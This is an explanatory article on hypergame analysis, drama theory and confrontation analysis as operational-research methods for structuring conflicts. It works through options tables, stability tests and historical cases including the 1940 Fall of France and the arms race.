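# Hypergames, drama theory and confrontation analysis as tools for structuring conflicts

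## Games, common knowledge and problem structuring

Hypergames, drama theory and confrontation analysis are methods for describing a conflict so that the people in it can see their choices more clearly. All three come from operational research, which builds models to help organisations make decisions. They borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An analyst who uses any of them lists the parties, what each could do, and how each ranks the possible results. Hypergame analysis gives each party its own picture of the conflict, which may be wrong. Drama theory deals with the demands, threats and promises that parties make before they act, and the reasons others have for doubting them. Confrontation analysis applies drama theory to live disputes, such as those that commanders face in peace operations.

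Computing a solution matters less in hypergames, drama theory and confrontation analysis than in ordinary game theory. Knowing the ordinary theory makes it easier to understand what their inventors gave up and why.

### What a game contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a game as having three parts, Γ = (N, S, u). N is a finite set of players. A strategy is a course of action open to one player, and S is the set of all combinations of the players' strategies. The payoff function u assigns each player a number for each combination. Two players with two strategies each have four possible combinations, which fit in a four-cell table. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

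Payoffs can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal payoffs only rank the outcomes, so a player prefers an outcome with a payoff of 4 to one with a payoff of 3, but the size of the difference has no meaning. If payoffs are cardinal, the size of the difference also matters, and a player can weight payoffs by their probabilities and add them up.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if no player would rather have made its other move, given the others' moves. Checking this requires only each player's ranking of the outcomes.

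### Three two-player games

Three small games recur in discussions of conflict. In each, two players choose between cooperating and acting selfishly, which game theorists call "defecting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses four letters for the results: R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) for a player who defects alone, and S (sucker) for a player who cooperates alone. The games differ only in how the players rank these four results.

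| Result for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| This player alone defects (T) | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Both defect (P) | 3rd | 4th | 3rd |
| This player alone cooperates (S) | 4th | 3rd | 4th |
| Equilibria from the ranking alone | Both defect | One defects and the other cooperates (two such cells) | Both cooperate; both defect |

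In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. If the other stays silent, a suspect who confesses goes free (T) instead of serving a token sentence (R). If the other confesses, a suspect who also confesses gets early parole (P) instead of serving serious time (S). Since T > R > P > S, confessing is better either way, so both confess. This mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but it leaves both worse off than if they had stayed silent.

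Researchers have disagreed about whether an equilibrium predicts what players will do since they first studied this game, the best-known example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working on it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, doubted that such an equilibrium should be called a solution. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and that people cannot reason backwards through so many moves.

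Chicken (T > R > S > P) is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving is the cooperative move. Each driver most wants to hold course while the other swerves, and least wants a collision. If they collide or both swerve, either driver would have done better by changing only their own move. The stable outcomes are therefore the two in which exactly one driver swerves, but the ranking does not determine which driver that is.

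With cardinal payoffs, Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomize between swerving and holding course. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they collide. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If a driver expects the other to swerve with probability p, swerving is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, and holding course is worth 4p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so if both drivers swerve with that probability, neither can gain by changing, and they collide with probability 1/9. If a collision is worth −7 instead of 0, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the equilibrium probability of swerving rises to 9/10 and the probability of a collision falls to 1/100. An analyst who knows only the ranking can therefore find the first two equilibria but not the probabilities in the third.

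The stag hunt in its most common form has the ranking R > T ≥ P > S, though some versions put P above T. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both like the shared stag best, but each prefers hare if the other goes after hare, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Doubt about whether the other will join in can keep them from the stag. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting in vain for a partner 0. Stag is then the better choice only if the chance of the other's joining in is above three in four. A hunter who assumes even odds expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, each choosing stag with probability three in four. These games are also called "assurance" or "trust" games. In drama theory, however, a "trust dilemma" is a party's doubt that another will carry out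 its part of a proposal.

Mutual defection looks the same from outside in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but the two games call for different remedies, so an adviser who mistakes one for the other will recommend the wrong remedy. In the stag hunt, players will cooperate if they expect others to, so they need a reason to expect it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, players would defect even if they were certain that others would cooperate, so their payoffs have to change.

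### Who knows what

So far, each player has had the correct table. Standard treatments also assume that each player is rational and knows how the other values the outcomes, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and it is stronger than mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. First-level knowledge of A means that each player knows A, second-level knowledge means that each player knows there is first-level knowledge, and common knowledge is knowledge at every level. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, and Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976.

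The extra levels can change what people do. In one example, two of a group of diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, which everyone can already see, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have wiped her face if she had seen only clean ones, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. A public statement can thus change behaviour even when everyone already knows the facts it contains. Drama theory emphasises this because it examines conflicts at the point where all parties know one another's declared demands and intentions to be final.

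How much depends on common knowledge varies from game to game. In the prisoner's dilemma it is hardly needed, because defecting is better whatever the other player does, so players need to know only their own payoffs. Hypergame analysis deals with cases where a player mistakes the other's preferences. Suppose one player, Row, has the prisoner's dilemma ranking and the other, Column, has the stag hunt ranking. Row defects in any case. If Column knows Row's ranking, Column expects this and defects too. If Column believes Row also has the stag hunt ranking, Column may well cooperate and get its worst result. Both players would have acted rationally, but Column would have reasoned about a game that Row was not playing. An analyst who looked only at the players' true rankings would have forecast mutual defection.

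Even when players have common knowledge of the game, the outcome is not always predictable. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken have common knowledge only of the payoffs and of each other's rationality. All four outcomes remain possible, including the collision. If each driver is confident enough that the other will swerve, it is rational for both to hold course.

People who work on military conflicts have objected most strongly to the usual assumption that participants know each other's aims and options. Sipper (2020), in *Hypergaming for Cyber*, quotes an earlier claim that most real conflicts of any interest do not meet this condition, and that even people who have the same table in front of them may not be playing the same game. This is a fair description of war or diplomacy, but it does not by itself show that ordinary game theory has no answer. Theorists have long been able to model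 a player's uncertainty about the others with Bayesian games, and whether hypergames improve on these is a separate question.

### Problem structuring methods

Some of the doubts came from inside the field. The psychologist Andrew Colman points out that persuasive formal solutions exist only for two-person games of pure opposition, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and few real disputes are like that. He adds that people can work out only the simplest games. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) recalled hoping that game theory might turn towards applications and judged that hope mistaken. He named Nigel Howard, who founded the line of work that leads to drama theory, among the few exceptions.

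Operational research was meanwhile having a similar crisis. Its mathematical techniques worked once everyone agreed what the problem was, but offered little help in reaching that agreement. C. West Churchman drew attention to this gap in a 1967 editorial on "wicked" problems, a term he took from the design professor Horst Rittel. According to *Only Connect!* (Lane and Rosenhead, 1994), a problem is tame if those concerned agree on what it is, or if the analyst can assume that they do. It is wicked if interested parties interpret it in conflicting ways, so that an analysis may support one party's interpretation without solving anything for the others.

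Problem structuring methods, developed in response, help a group agree on what its problem is before anyone tries to solve it. Mingers and Rosenhead (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, ask how models built on participants' differing perceptions can help them settle what they might agree to do. They describe models that use ordinary language and diagrams lay people can follow, and a facilitator who guides the discussion but leaves its content to the group. Some of these methods merge maps of how different people explain the same situation, and others compare packages of decisions under uncertainty. Mingers and Rosenhead count drama theory among these methods. *Hypergame Analysis* (2013), in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, also classes hypergame analysis as a problem structuring method and identifies its key feature as the ability to represent actors'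 differing perceptions.

This kind of work is usually called "soft", and a soft game model differs from a conventional one in several respects. Preferences are only ranked, so nobody has to say how many times worse a war would be than a humiliating treaty. As in Chicken, however, odds cannot be calculated without measured payoffs. Ranking is not unique to soft methods, since the textbook prisoner's dilemma needs nothing more. The participants also build the model themselves, or at least supply and correct its contents, whereas a conventional analyst might write down the table alone. Soft modelling also stops at a different point. Rosenhead's *What's the Problem?* describes two acceptable results: a well-defined project that conventional techniques can take over, or a situation clear enough for those responsible to agree on a course of action. Either can be useful even if no one has computed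 an equilibrium.

Mingers, writing for INFORMS (2009), calls these methods rigorous and very successful in practice. He is one of their leading advocates, and success is hard to measure when the product is somebody's better understanding. Mingers and Rosenhead concede that the methods were almost absent from American teaching and journals, which they attribute partly to what prestigious journals would publish. They do not claim that the methods can replace mathematics, which is still needed for tasks such as scheduling an oil refinery. Lane and Rosenhead record a more awkward worry, about workshops in which some participants have much more power than others. This worry applies especially to models of conflict, because the other side is often absent from the workshop.

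### From metagames to confrontation analysis

These methods developed from one another, largely through the work of the same few people. In *Paradoxes of Rationality*, which MIT Press first published in 1971, Nigel Howard rebuilt game theory on a non-quantitative basis under the name of metagames. He wanted a technique for real conflicts as they happened, but he proved his results using abstract set theory, so this "soft" tradition began in formal mathematics. Analysts first applied his method to questions such as the arms race and nuclear proliferation. In 1977 Peter Bennett coined the term "hypergame" for conflicts in which the players see different games. Howard began to devise drama theory at the start of the 1990s. His work and Bennett's came together in January 1993, when *Manifesto for a Theory of Drama and Irrational Choice* (Howard, Bennett and colleagues, 1993) set out to go beyond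 the model of rational choice on which game theory rests and to bring emotion into the analysis. Confrontation analysis followed in the late 1990s, and Howard's book of that name appeared in 1999.

In an early application, *The arms race as a hypergame*, Bennett and Dando (1982) noted that the arms race of their day had many possible explanations, some of them incompatible. They built several simple models, each based on different perceptions that might lie behind the states' actions. Incompatible models cannot be combined into one forecast, but a policymaker may still learn from them that a move meant as reassurance would look like a threat if the other side held a certain belief, and that it would be worth finding out whether it does. Researchers dispute whether models of this kind can also forecast well. A harder question, on which the value of all these methods depends, is what people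 can learn from a model that does not predict the outcome, and how they would know that they had learned it.

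## Options tables and the test of stability

The core technique of what Howard called metagame analysis was the analysis of options. A payoff table becomes clumsy with three or more players because each player adds a dimension. Howard replaced the table's cells with a list of yes-or-no options, so a new player adds only a few rows.

An analyst starts with the issues in dispute, identifies who controls each one, and lists what those parties could do. Each column of the table is a scenario, showing which options every party takes and which it does not. According to Bennett's *Confrontation Analysis*, the analyst then removes the combinations that cannot occur, compares the parties' preferences and looks for stable scenarios.

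A scenario is stable if each improvement open to any party can be met with a sanction. An improvement is a scenario that a party prefers to the one being tested and can reach by changing only its own options. A sanction is a response by the other parties that leaves that party no better off for having made the improvement.

### An arms-limitation table

In an invented dispute over a new missile, states A and B can each choose whether to build it and whether to admit foreign inspectors to their missile sites. These four yes-or-no options make 2⁴ = 16 scenarios. If both states bar foreigners from any site where construction is under way, neither can build and admit inspectors at the same time, which rules out seven of the sixteen. The analyst removes these seven because they are impossible, but must keep combinations that merely look foolish, because the analysis is meant to find out whether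 a party would choose them.

Ranking the nine remaining scenarios one by one would be tedious. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, who extended Howard's work at the University of Waterloo in Canada, published a shortcut in 1988. The analyst lists a party's wishes in order of importance, with each wish outweighing all those below it combined. Suppose A's first wish is that B not build the missile, its second is to build its own, its third is that B admit inspectors, and its last is to keep inspectors out of its own sites. The analyst scores these wishes 8, 4, 2 and 1, then adds up the points for the wishes each scenario satisfies. The totals are used only to rank the scenarios. B has the same wishes with the roles reversed.

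| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builds | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A admits inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| B builds | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B admits inspectors | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A's ranking (1 = best) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
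| B's ranking (1 = best) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Scenario 1 is the full agreement, in which neither state builds and both admit inspectors. It is A's fourth-best scenario, and A can improve on it in two ways. A could expel the inspectors and build, which would give it its favourite scenario (7). B's sanction is to build too, which would leave A in its seventh-best scenario. Only closing B's own sites would not be a sanction, because A would still be in its second-best scenario. A could also expel the inspectors without building (4), but B could then leave A slightly worse off than under the agreement just by closing its own sites. The same reasoning applies to B, so the agreement is stable.

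Four other scenarios pass the test. In one, both states build (9); in another, neither builds and neither admits inspectors (5); and in the other two, neither builds but only one accepts inspection (2 and 4). The four scenarios in which only one state builds fail, because the state without the missile gains by building and its rival can do nothing next to make it regret that. The table therefore rules out one-sided armament, but it leaves open whether there will be a race or a treaty, and what inspection, if any, a treaty would require. A negotiator can use it to list the agreements that could hold and the threat on which each depends.

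### Why mutual restraint passes

Without the inspectors, four scenarios remain, and both states rank them as in the prisoner's dilemma, with not building as the cooperative move. Mutual restraint is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. In Howard's test, the analyst also considers how the other state could respond. If A builds and B builds in response, A ends up in an arms race, which it likes less than mutual restraint, so mutual restraint passes the test. Mutual building also passes, since neither state can improve on it alone.

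Hipel, Fang and Kilgour (2019), in *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, get the same two results for the United States and China deciding whether to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. They report that Howard called it a "breakdown of rationality" when the cooperative outcome fails Nash's test. He found another breakdown in Chicken, where the outcome in which both drivers swerve also fails the test.

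Howard originally reached his test by studying "metagames" rather than by picturing moves and replies. Following a suggestion of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, he studied the game that would exist if one player chose after the others, knowing their choices. Suppose B can choose a policy instead of a single move, for example "match whatever A does". Against that policy A does best to restrain itself. But B is then tempted to drop the policy and build, so there is still no cooperative equilibrium. Now suppose A knows B's policy when it chooses, and restrains itself only if that policy is to match. If B adopts any other policy, A builds, and B gets at best an arms race. If B matches, both states restrain themselves and neither can gain by changing its plan, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Howard extended this construction without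 limit and proved theorems that let an analyst find the stable scenarios by looking only at the original table.

This analysis is consistent with the standard account of the prisoner's dilemma, which describes a different situation in which two suspects in separate cells choose once and cannot respond to each other. Howard's test suits a lasting situation in which each side can see what the other has done and has time to respond. Arms programmes often fit that description, but a state that could finish its missiles in secret, or too quickly for the other side to respond in time, would have little reason to fear the sanction. The yes-or-no table does not record speed or secrecy, so the analyst has to judge both separately.

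### Whether the sanction is credible

Howard defined two versions of the test. In the looser one, general metarationality, the others need only be able to respond in a way that leaves the party no better off than before. In the stricter one, symmetric metarationality, the party must also be unable to escape that response. In the arms table, if A expels the inspectors and B only closes its own sites, A can go on to build and reach its second-best scenario, so B's response hurts A only until A builds. If B builds instead, A cannot get back to any scenario as good as the agreement. The agreement passes the stricter test only because B can respond by building.

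Both versions leave out whether the others would want to respond. Hipel and Fraser objected that a party may not wish to harm itself to punish someone else. Under their own test, sequential stability, a response counts as a sanction only if it improves the outcome for the party making it. They called such sanctions credible. This requirement makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Once A has built the missile, B prefers an arms race to being the only state without one, so B would want to carry out its threat to build.

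In Chicken, each state ranks an arms race last, below being left behind. Mutual restraint still passes both versions of Howard's test, because B could build missiles in reply and A could not then recover its position. It fails Fraser and Hipel's test, because B would rather tolerate A's missiles than start the race. Their test therefore agrees with Howard's on the prisoner's dilemma but not on Chicken.

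Which is right depends on whether people carry out threats that hurt themselves, and a ranking of scenarios doesn't show whether they do. Howard later required sanctions to be credible too, but he thought a party could make a threat credible even if it initially preferred not to carry it out. It could do this by coming to want to carry it out, by seeming irrational or by deceit. Drama theory grew largely out of this idea.

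At least one scenario always passes Fraser and Hipel's test if preferences are consistent (a party that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z) and if any scenario a party can reach in two steps it can also reach in one. This is reassuring, because every conflict has some outcome. Hipel and colleagues also claim that in practice the test always predicts reasonable resolutions, but Hipel is one of its inventors, and "reasonable" is a weak standard. When several scenarios pass and only one occurs, they treat the others as explanations of what else might have happened, which makes it hard for any single case to count against the test.

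### Which moves are possible

A party often cannot switch its options on or off at will, but an analyst who works from an options table normally assumes that it can. In 1987 Marc Kilgour, Hipel and Liping Fang published the graph model for conflict resolution, which drops this assumption. The analyst draws each scenario as a point and, for each party, draws arrows from each point to the scenarios that party can reach in a single step. The model is written G = (N, S, (Aᵢ), (≽ᵢ)), where N is the set of parties and S the set of feasible scenarios. Aᵢ is the set of arrows that party i controls, and ≽ᵢ is that party's preference between any two scenarios.

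The tests can then be stated in terms of arrows. Suppose party i is considering a move from scenario s to an improvement t. In the notation of *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), the others have a general sanction if they can move from t to some scenario s″ with s ≽ᵢ s″, meaning that i likes s″ no better than s. A sequential sanction also requires every step from t to s″ to be an improvement for the party that takes it. With three or more parties, several of the others may make moves on the way to s″, but no party may move twice in a row.

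Removing a single arrow can change which outcomes are stable. If B had no factory able to make the missile in the prisoner's dilemma version of the arms dispute, its preferences would be the same, but the arrow from "A alone builds" to "both build" would be gone. A could then build without fear of a reply, so mutual restraint would no longer be stable. An analyst who listed "build" among B's options without checking whether B could do it would wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was stable.

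Some arrows run in only one direction. Hipel and colleagues give the example of a country that abandons its emissions policies and then finds them extremely hard to reinstate. In other conflicts, arrows controlled by different parties lead to the same scenario. They observe that after an all-out nuclear war, it would hardly matter who had launched first.

The graph model also allows circular preferences, as when somebody prefers water to tea, tea to coffee and coffee to water. Committees and coalitions can easily end up with such preferences. There is then no guarantee that some scenario will pass the sequential test, but other results still hold. For example, a scenario that passes the Nash test also passes all the others, because there are no improvements to sanction. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs of how the tests are related,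 which hold even when preferences are circular.

### From arms control to water disputes

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki in November 1969, two years before Howard's book came out. Their choices could be set out in an options table, and the arms race was an early subject for his method. This does not establish that either delegation used such a table, or that using one changed the talks.

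In 1980 Hipel and Fraser published a model, with four parties and nine options, of the environmental dispute between Canada and the United States over the Garrison Diversion Unit. In the same year they modelled the two countries' dispute over sharing the water of the Poplar River, with three parties and twelve options.

### Too many scenarios

Those models also show how quickly the tables grow, since each added option doubles the number of scenarios. Nine options give 512 combinations, ten give 1,024, and the twelve in the Poplar River model give 4,096, before the analyst removes any.

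Computers can list all the scenarios, and with a shortcut like Fraser and Hipel's they can rank them too. Bennett, who spent much of his career developing such methods, calls this a mixed blessing. He reports that people can usually see how a finished table works, but have trouble fitting a real case into one, because they find it hard to decide which options, or even which parties, to include. They worry about leaving out something important and end up with "embarrassingly many scenarios", even after making sweeping assumptions about what cannot happen. With a large model, they may then lose track of what the scenarios mean, and understand the output only if they already had a good idea of the answer. This is a serious objection to a method meant to help people understand their situation.

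He replies that an analyst can start from one scenario, such as the present situation or a proposed treaty, and look only for improvements and sanctions from there, without filling in the whole table. Suppose four parties share ten options, two of them with three options each and two with two. A party with three options can reach at most seven other scenarios by itself, and a party with two can reach three. The analyst then has twenty moves to check, instead of 1,023 other scenarios to rank. Most of the twenty will be moves that the party concerned would not want to make, and the analyst needs to find only one sanction against each of the rest. Drama theory narrows the search further, to the scenarios that the parties publicly demand or threaten.

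Conclusions from an incomplete table are provisional. An option that the analyst overlooked may give a party a new improvement, and an agreement that seemed stable will fail. If A could have its missiles built on an ally's territory, for instance, inspectors at A's own sites would never see them. An overlooked option may also provide a sanction where there seemed to be none. If B has no missile factory but could cut off A's fuel supply, that threat might be enough to keep A from building.

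## Hypergames, in which each player sees a different game

The people in a conflict can overlook parts of it, just as an analyst can leave something out of an options table. When they see the conflict differently, each acts on their own view of it. Hypergame analysis therefore replaces the single table with one for each player, listing the players, options and preferences as that player believes them to be. Each table is called a perceived game, and the full set is a hypergame.

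Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write a hypergame as H = (N, {Gᵢ}), where N is the set of players and Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ) is the game that player i perceives. Nᵢ is the set of players that i knows about, Aᵢ gives the options that i believes each player has, and Rᵢ gives how i believes each player ranks the outcomes. Gᵢ also includes i's own options and preferences, so anyone given Gᵢ alone could solve it as an ordinary game, with no sign that the other players saw different games. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, remark that nobody except "God" can know the whole hypergame, though in practice the analyst takes that position.

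A player may be unaware of a rival or an option, may imagine an option that doesn't exist, or may misjudge how someone else ranks the outcomes. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate a missing option with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know about scissors. Under the usual scoring, that player should always choose paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. An opponent who assumes that everyone knows all three moves has no reason to favour any of them and picks each a third of the time. An opponent who realises that the player does not know about scissors chooses scissors and wins.

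### Levels of awareness

Both opponents in that example know the full game, but only one of them knows that the other player does not. Hypergame analysts describe this difference using levels. In a first-level hypergame, nobody realises that the perceived games differ, and each player assumes that its own game is common knowledge. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player realises that the games differ. That player needs separate tables for its own view of the conflict and the view it attributes to someone else. In a third-level hypergame, players also have beliefs about the views that others attribute to them.

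The number of tables rises quickly with the level of the hypergame. Brumley (2003) gives the number as pⁿ for p players at level n in *HYPANT*, a thesis on software for solving hypergames. Two players at the third level therefore need eight tables. Fraser and Hipel, whose stability test the analyst usually applies to each table, thought it unnecessary to go beyond the third level. Trencsenyi and colleagues also stop there, citing experiments in which people seldom reasoned more than three levels deep.

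Fraser and Hipel's study of the D-Day landings illustrates the use of a third level. The Allies could invade at Normandy or Calais, and the Germans could defend one or the other. Each side knew the other's options, but the Allies worked to mislead the Germans about which landing they preferred. Brumley recounts that the Allies let the Germans find out they were buying maps of the Calais region, and made broadcasts directing German pilots there. The Allies expected the Germans to take Normandy for a feint and defend Calais. The Germans did expect a landing at Calais, but they also believed the Allies had been fooled into thinking that the feint had worked and that the Germans would defend Normandy. To record this mistake, an analyst needs a table for what the Germans thought the Allies expected them to do. Combining the two sides' choices gives a landing in Normandy while the Germans defend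 Calais, which is what happened.

### A missing option: the Fall of France

Germany attacked in the west in May 1940. Three days later its forces crossed the River Meuse, and the Allied defence collapsed. Cranfield University's *The Art of Organisational Resilience* describes the defeat of France as one of the great surprises of the twentieth century. Many people at the time blamed an incompetent High Command. In a 1979 study, Bennett and Dando asked whether the French plan might have been reasonable given what the French believed.

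The French command expected Germany either to attack the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the Franco-German border, or to come through Belgium in the north. The hilly, wooded Ardennes lay between the two, and the French thought the terrain too difficult for a major attack. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reproduces Bennett and Dando's payoffs. The first number in each cell is Germany's, the second is France's, and higher is better.

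| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

Every pair adds up to five because Bennett and Dando assumed that both commands judged the outcomes equally well, and that anything good for one side was equally bad for the other. They allowed the French to be wrong only about the list of options.

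The game the French perceived consists of the four cells at the top left. In those cells Germany does better by attacking in the north, whatever France does (4 rather than 1, or 3 rather than 2). France's best reply is to reinforce the north, which gives it 2 instead of 1. These two moves form the only equilibrium, so the French had good reason to send their army north. Bennett and Dando concluded that the plan had no fault in game-theoretic terms, since it covered every German move that the French had considered.

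Suppose the Germans, who saw all nine cells, had believed that the French saw them too. The only equilibrium of the full table has Germany attacking in the north while France keeps a force ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes. Germany gets 3, but would get only 2 by attacking through the Ardennes. So the Germans had reason to use the extra option only if they knew that the French would not be ready for it. Bennett and Dando assumed that German intelligence had learned of the French plan, which makes this a second-level hypergame. If the Germans knew that France would reinforce the north, they had only to compare their three payoffs in the middle column, where attacking through the Ardennes gave the highest, 5.

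Together, the two choices produce an Ardennes attack against an army that has gone north. France expected 2 and got 0. The French table does not contain this outcome, so it is a clear case of strategic surprise, a result that a player does not expect because its perceived game is wrong or incomplete.

Fraser and Hipel later analysed the same campaign with a different table. They left out the French counter-attack and used a plain ranking of the six remaining outcomes.

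| France | Germany | France's ranking (1 = best) | Germany's ranking (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the Maginot Line | Attacks the Maginot Line | 1 | 6 |
| Moves north | Attacks the Maginot Line | 2 | 5 |
| Moves north | Attacks in the north | 3 | 4 |
| Defends the Maginot Line | Attacks through the Ardennes | 4 | 3 |
| Moves north | Attacks through the Ardennes | 5 | 1 |
| Defends the Maginot Line | Attacks in the north | 6 | 2 |

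No outcome passes Nash's test, because in every row at least one side would rather have made a different move. Two outcomes, both with Germany attacking through the Ardennes, pass Fraser and Hipel's test, which allows for credible sanctions. If the French have moved north, they would rather be at the Maginot Line, but Germany could then switch its attack to the north and leave them with their worst result. If the French are at the Maginot Line, Germany would rather attack in the north, but France could then move north to meet it, leaving Germany worse off than in the Ardennes. Fraser and Hipel list both outcomes as possible resolutions of the whole hypergame. The French knew of only two German options and so had reason to choose only the move north. That leaves the outcome in which France moved north and Germany attacked through the Ardennes, which is what happened.

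The two studies also disagree about France's preferences. In Fraser and Hipel's version of the game as the French perceived it, the French prefer meeting a German attack in the north to having their army there while Germany attacks the Maginot Line. Bennett and Dando reverse this order. This doesn't change the result, because in both versions the French expect an attack in the north and prefer to meet it there. The explanation depends on the missing option, so it could hold even if an analyst got the finer rankings quite wrong.

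Fraser and Hipel applied the same approach to the Suez Crisis with Shupe and Wright. *Nationalization of the Suez Canal* (Shupe et al., 1980) treats Egypt's seizure of the canal in 1956 as another strategic surprise.

### Mistaken preferences: the arms race

In their 1982 study of the arms race, Bennett and Dando considered the possibility that each side was arming mainly out of fear of the other, and asked why such a cycle of distrust was so hard to break. Here both players can know every option but misjudge each other's preferences.

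In a simple hypergame, two states, A and B, both rank the outcomes as in the stag hunt, with arming as the selfish move, but each believes the other ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome (1 = best) | A's own ranking | B's own ranking | B's ranking, as A believes | A's ranking, as B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A arms | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Only B arms | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
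| Both arm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A's perceived game combines A's own ranking with the one it attributes to B. In that game, B does better by arming whatever A does, so A expects B to arm. A would then get its third-best outcome by arming and its worst by not arming, so it arms. B reasons about A in the same way. Mutual arming is the only equilibrium in both perceived games. The actual game, which combines the two states' own rankings, has a second equilibrium in which neither state arms, and this is the outcome both want most.

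Each state now sees the other arm, as it had predicted. This is a first-level hypergame, so A also assumes that B knows A's real preferences. A therefore believes that B has nothing to fear, and concludes that B is building missiles to gain an advantage. Each new missile seems to confirm this. B reaches the same conclusion about A. Both are wrong, but neither has seen any evidence against its conclusion.

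If A accepted that B might have misjudged it, A would learn very little from the same missiles, because a frightened B and an ambitious B would both build them. A could tell the two apart by holding back and seeing how B responded. A frightened B that saw and understood A's restraint would prefer to hold back too. But A expects B to take advantage of any pause and leave A with its worst outcome, so the one test that could reveal the error looks too dangerous to try.

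Bennett and Dando argue that many bad decisions come from "asking the wrong question" rather than from incompetent analysis. Country A's defence ministry might ask how many missiles it needs to deter an ambitious country B. It could calculate the answer correctly and still make its position worse, because if B is only afraid, the extra missiles would alarm it. The ministry would do better to find out what B thinks A wants.

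In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) looked for evidence that the superpowers were in this position. He used survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the evidence fitted what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides like mutual disarmament best but each thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed. The Soviet evidence is weaker than the American, because the stand-ins may not think as the real leaders did. The evidence for both countries is also limited because politicians have good reason to say they favour disarmament, whatever they would do if the other side disarmed first.

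In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled the prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma had since become the more accurate model. If he was right, a diagnosis of the conflict that was correct in one decade could have been wrong in another.

He also tested whether the diagnosis matters. In an experiment reported in his second article titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) placed subjects in either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma, against a strategy that either kept to the status quo or made disarmament initiatives. The status quo strategy sustained competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions in both dilemmas. The initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the tables would suggest, since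 only the players in a perceptual dilemma like mutual restraint best. Because the experimenter decided which dilemma each subject faced, the result cannot show which one the superpowers were in.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Both states in the arms race get the outcome they expected, whereas France in 1940 did not. Sasaki and Kijima define two kinds of equilibrium that distinguish these cases. In a hyper Nash equilibrium, each player uses a strategy that belongs to some Nash equilibrium of its own perceived game. The players' expectations need not agree, and the result may surprise all of them. In a stable hyper Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of every perceived game, so each player could have expected what the others do.

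Trencsenyi calls the stable kind of equilibrium "strong" and the other "weak", while Trencsenyi and colleagues use "hypergame Nash equilibrium" for the stable kind alone. Readers therefore need to check which kind is meant when a paper says that a hypergame has an equilibrium.

Sasaki and Kijima show the difference with a couple who have to choose separately where to go on a date. The boy prefers boxing and the girl prefers a concert, but each would rather be with the other than go out alone. Suppose he believes that she has no interest in boxing, and she believes that he has no interest in music. He goes to the concert expecting to meet her there, while she goes to the boxing expecting to meet him, so each ends up alone at the other's favourite event. This outcome is the only hyper Nash equilibrium, and it is not stable. Both are surprised and have a reason to find out what went wrong, so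 their second date will be a different game.

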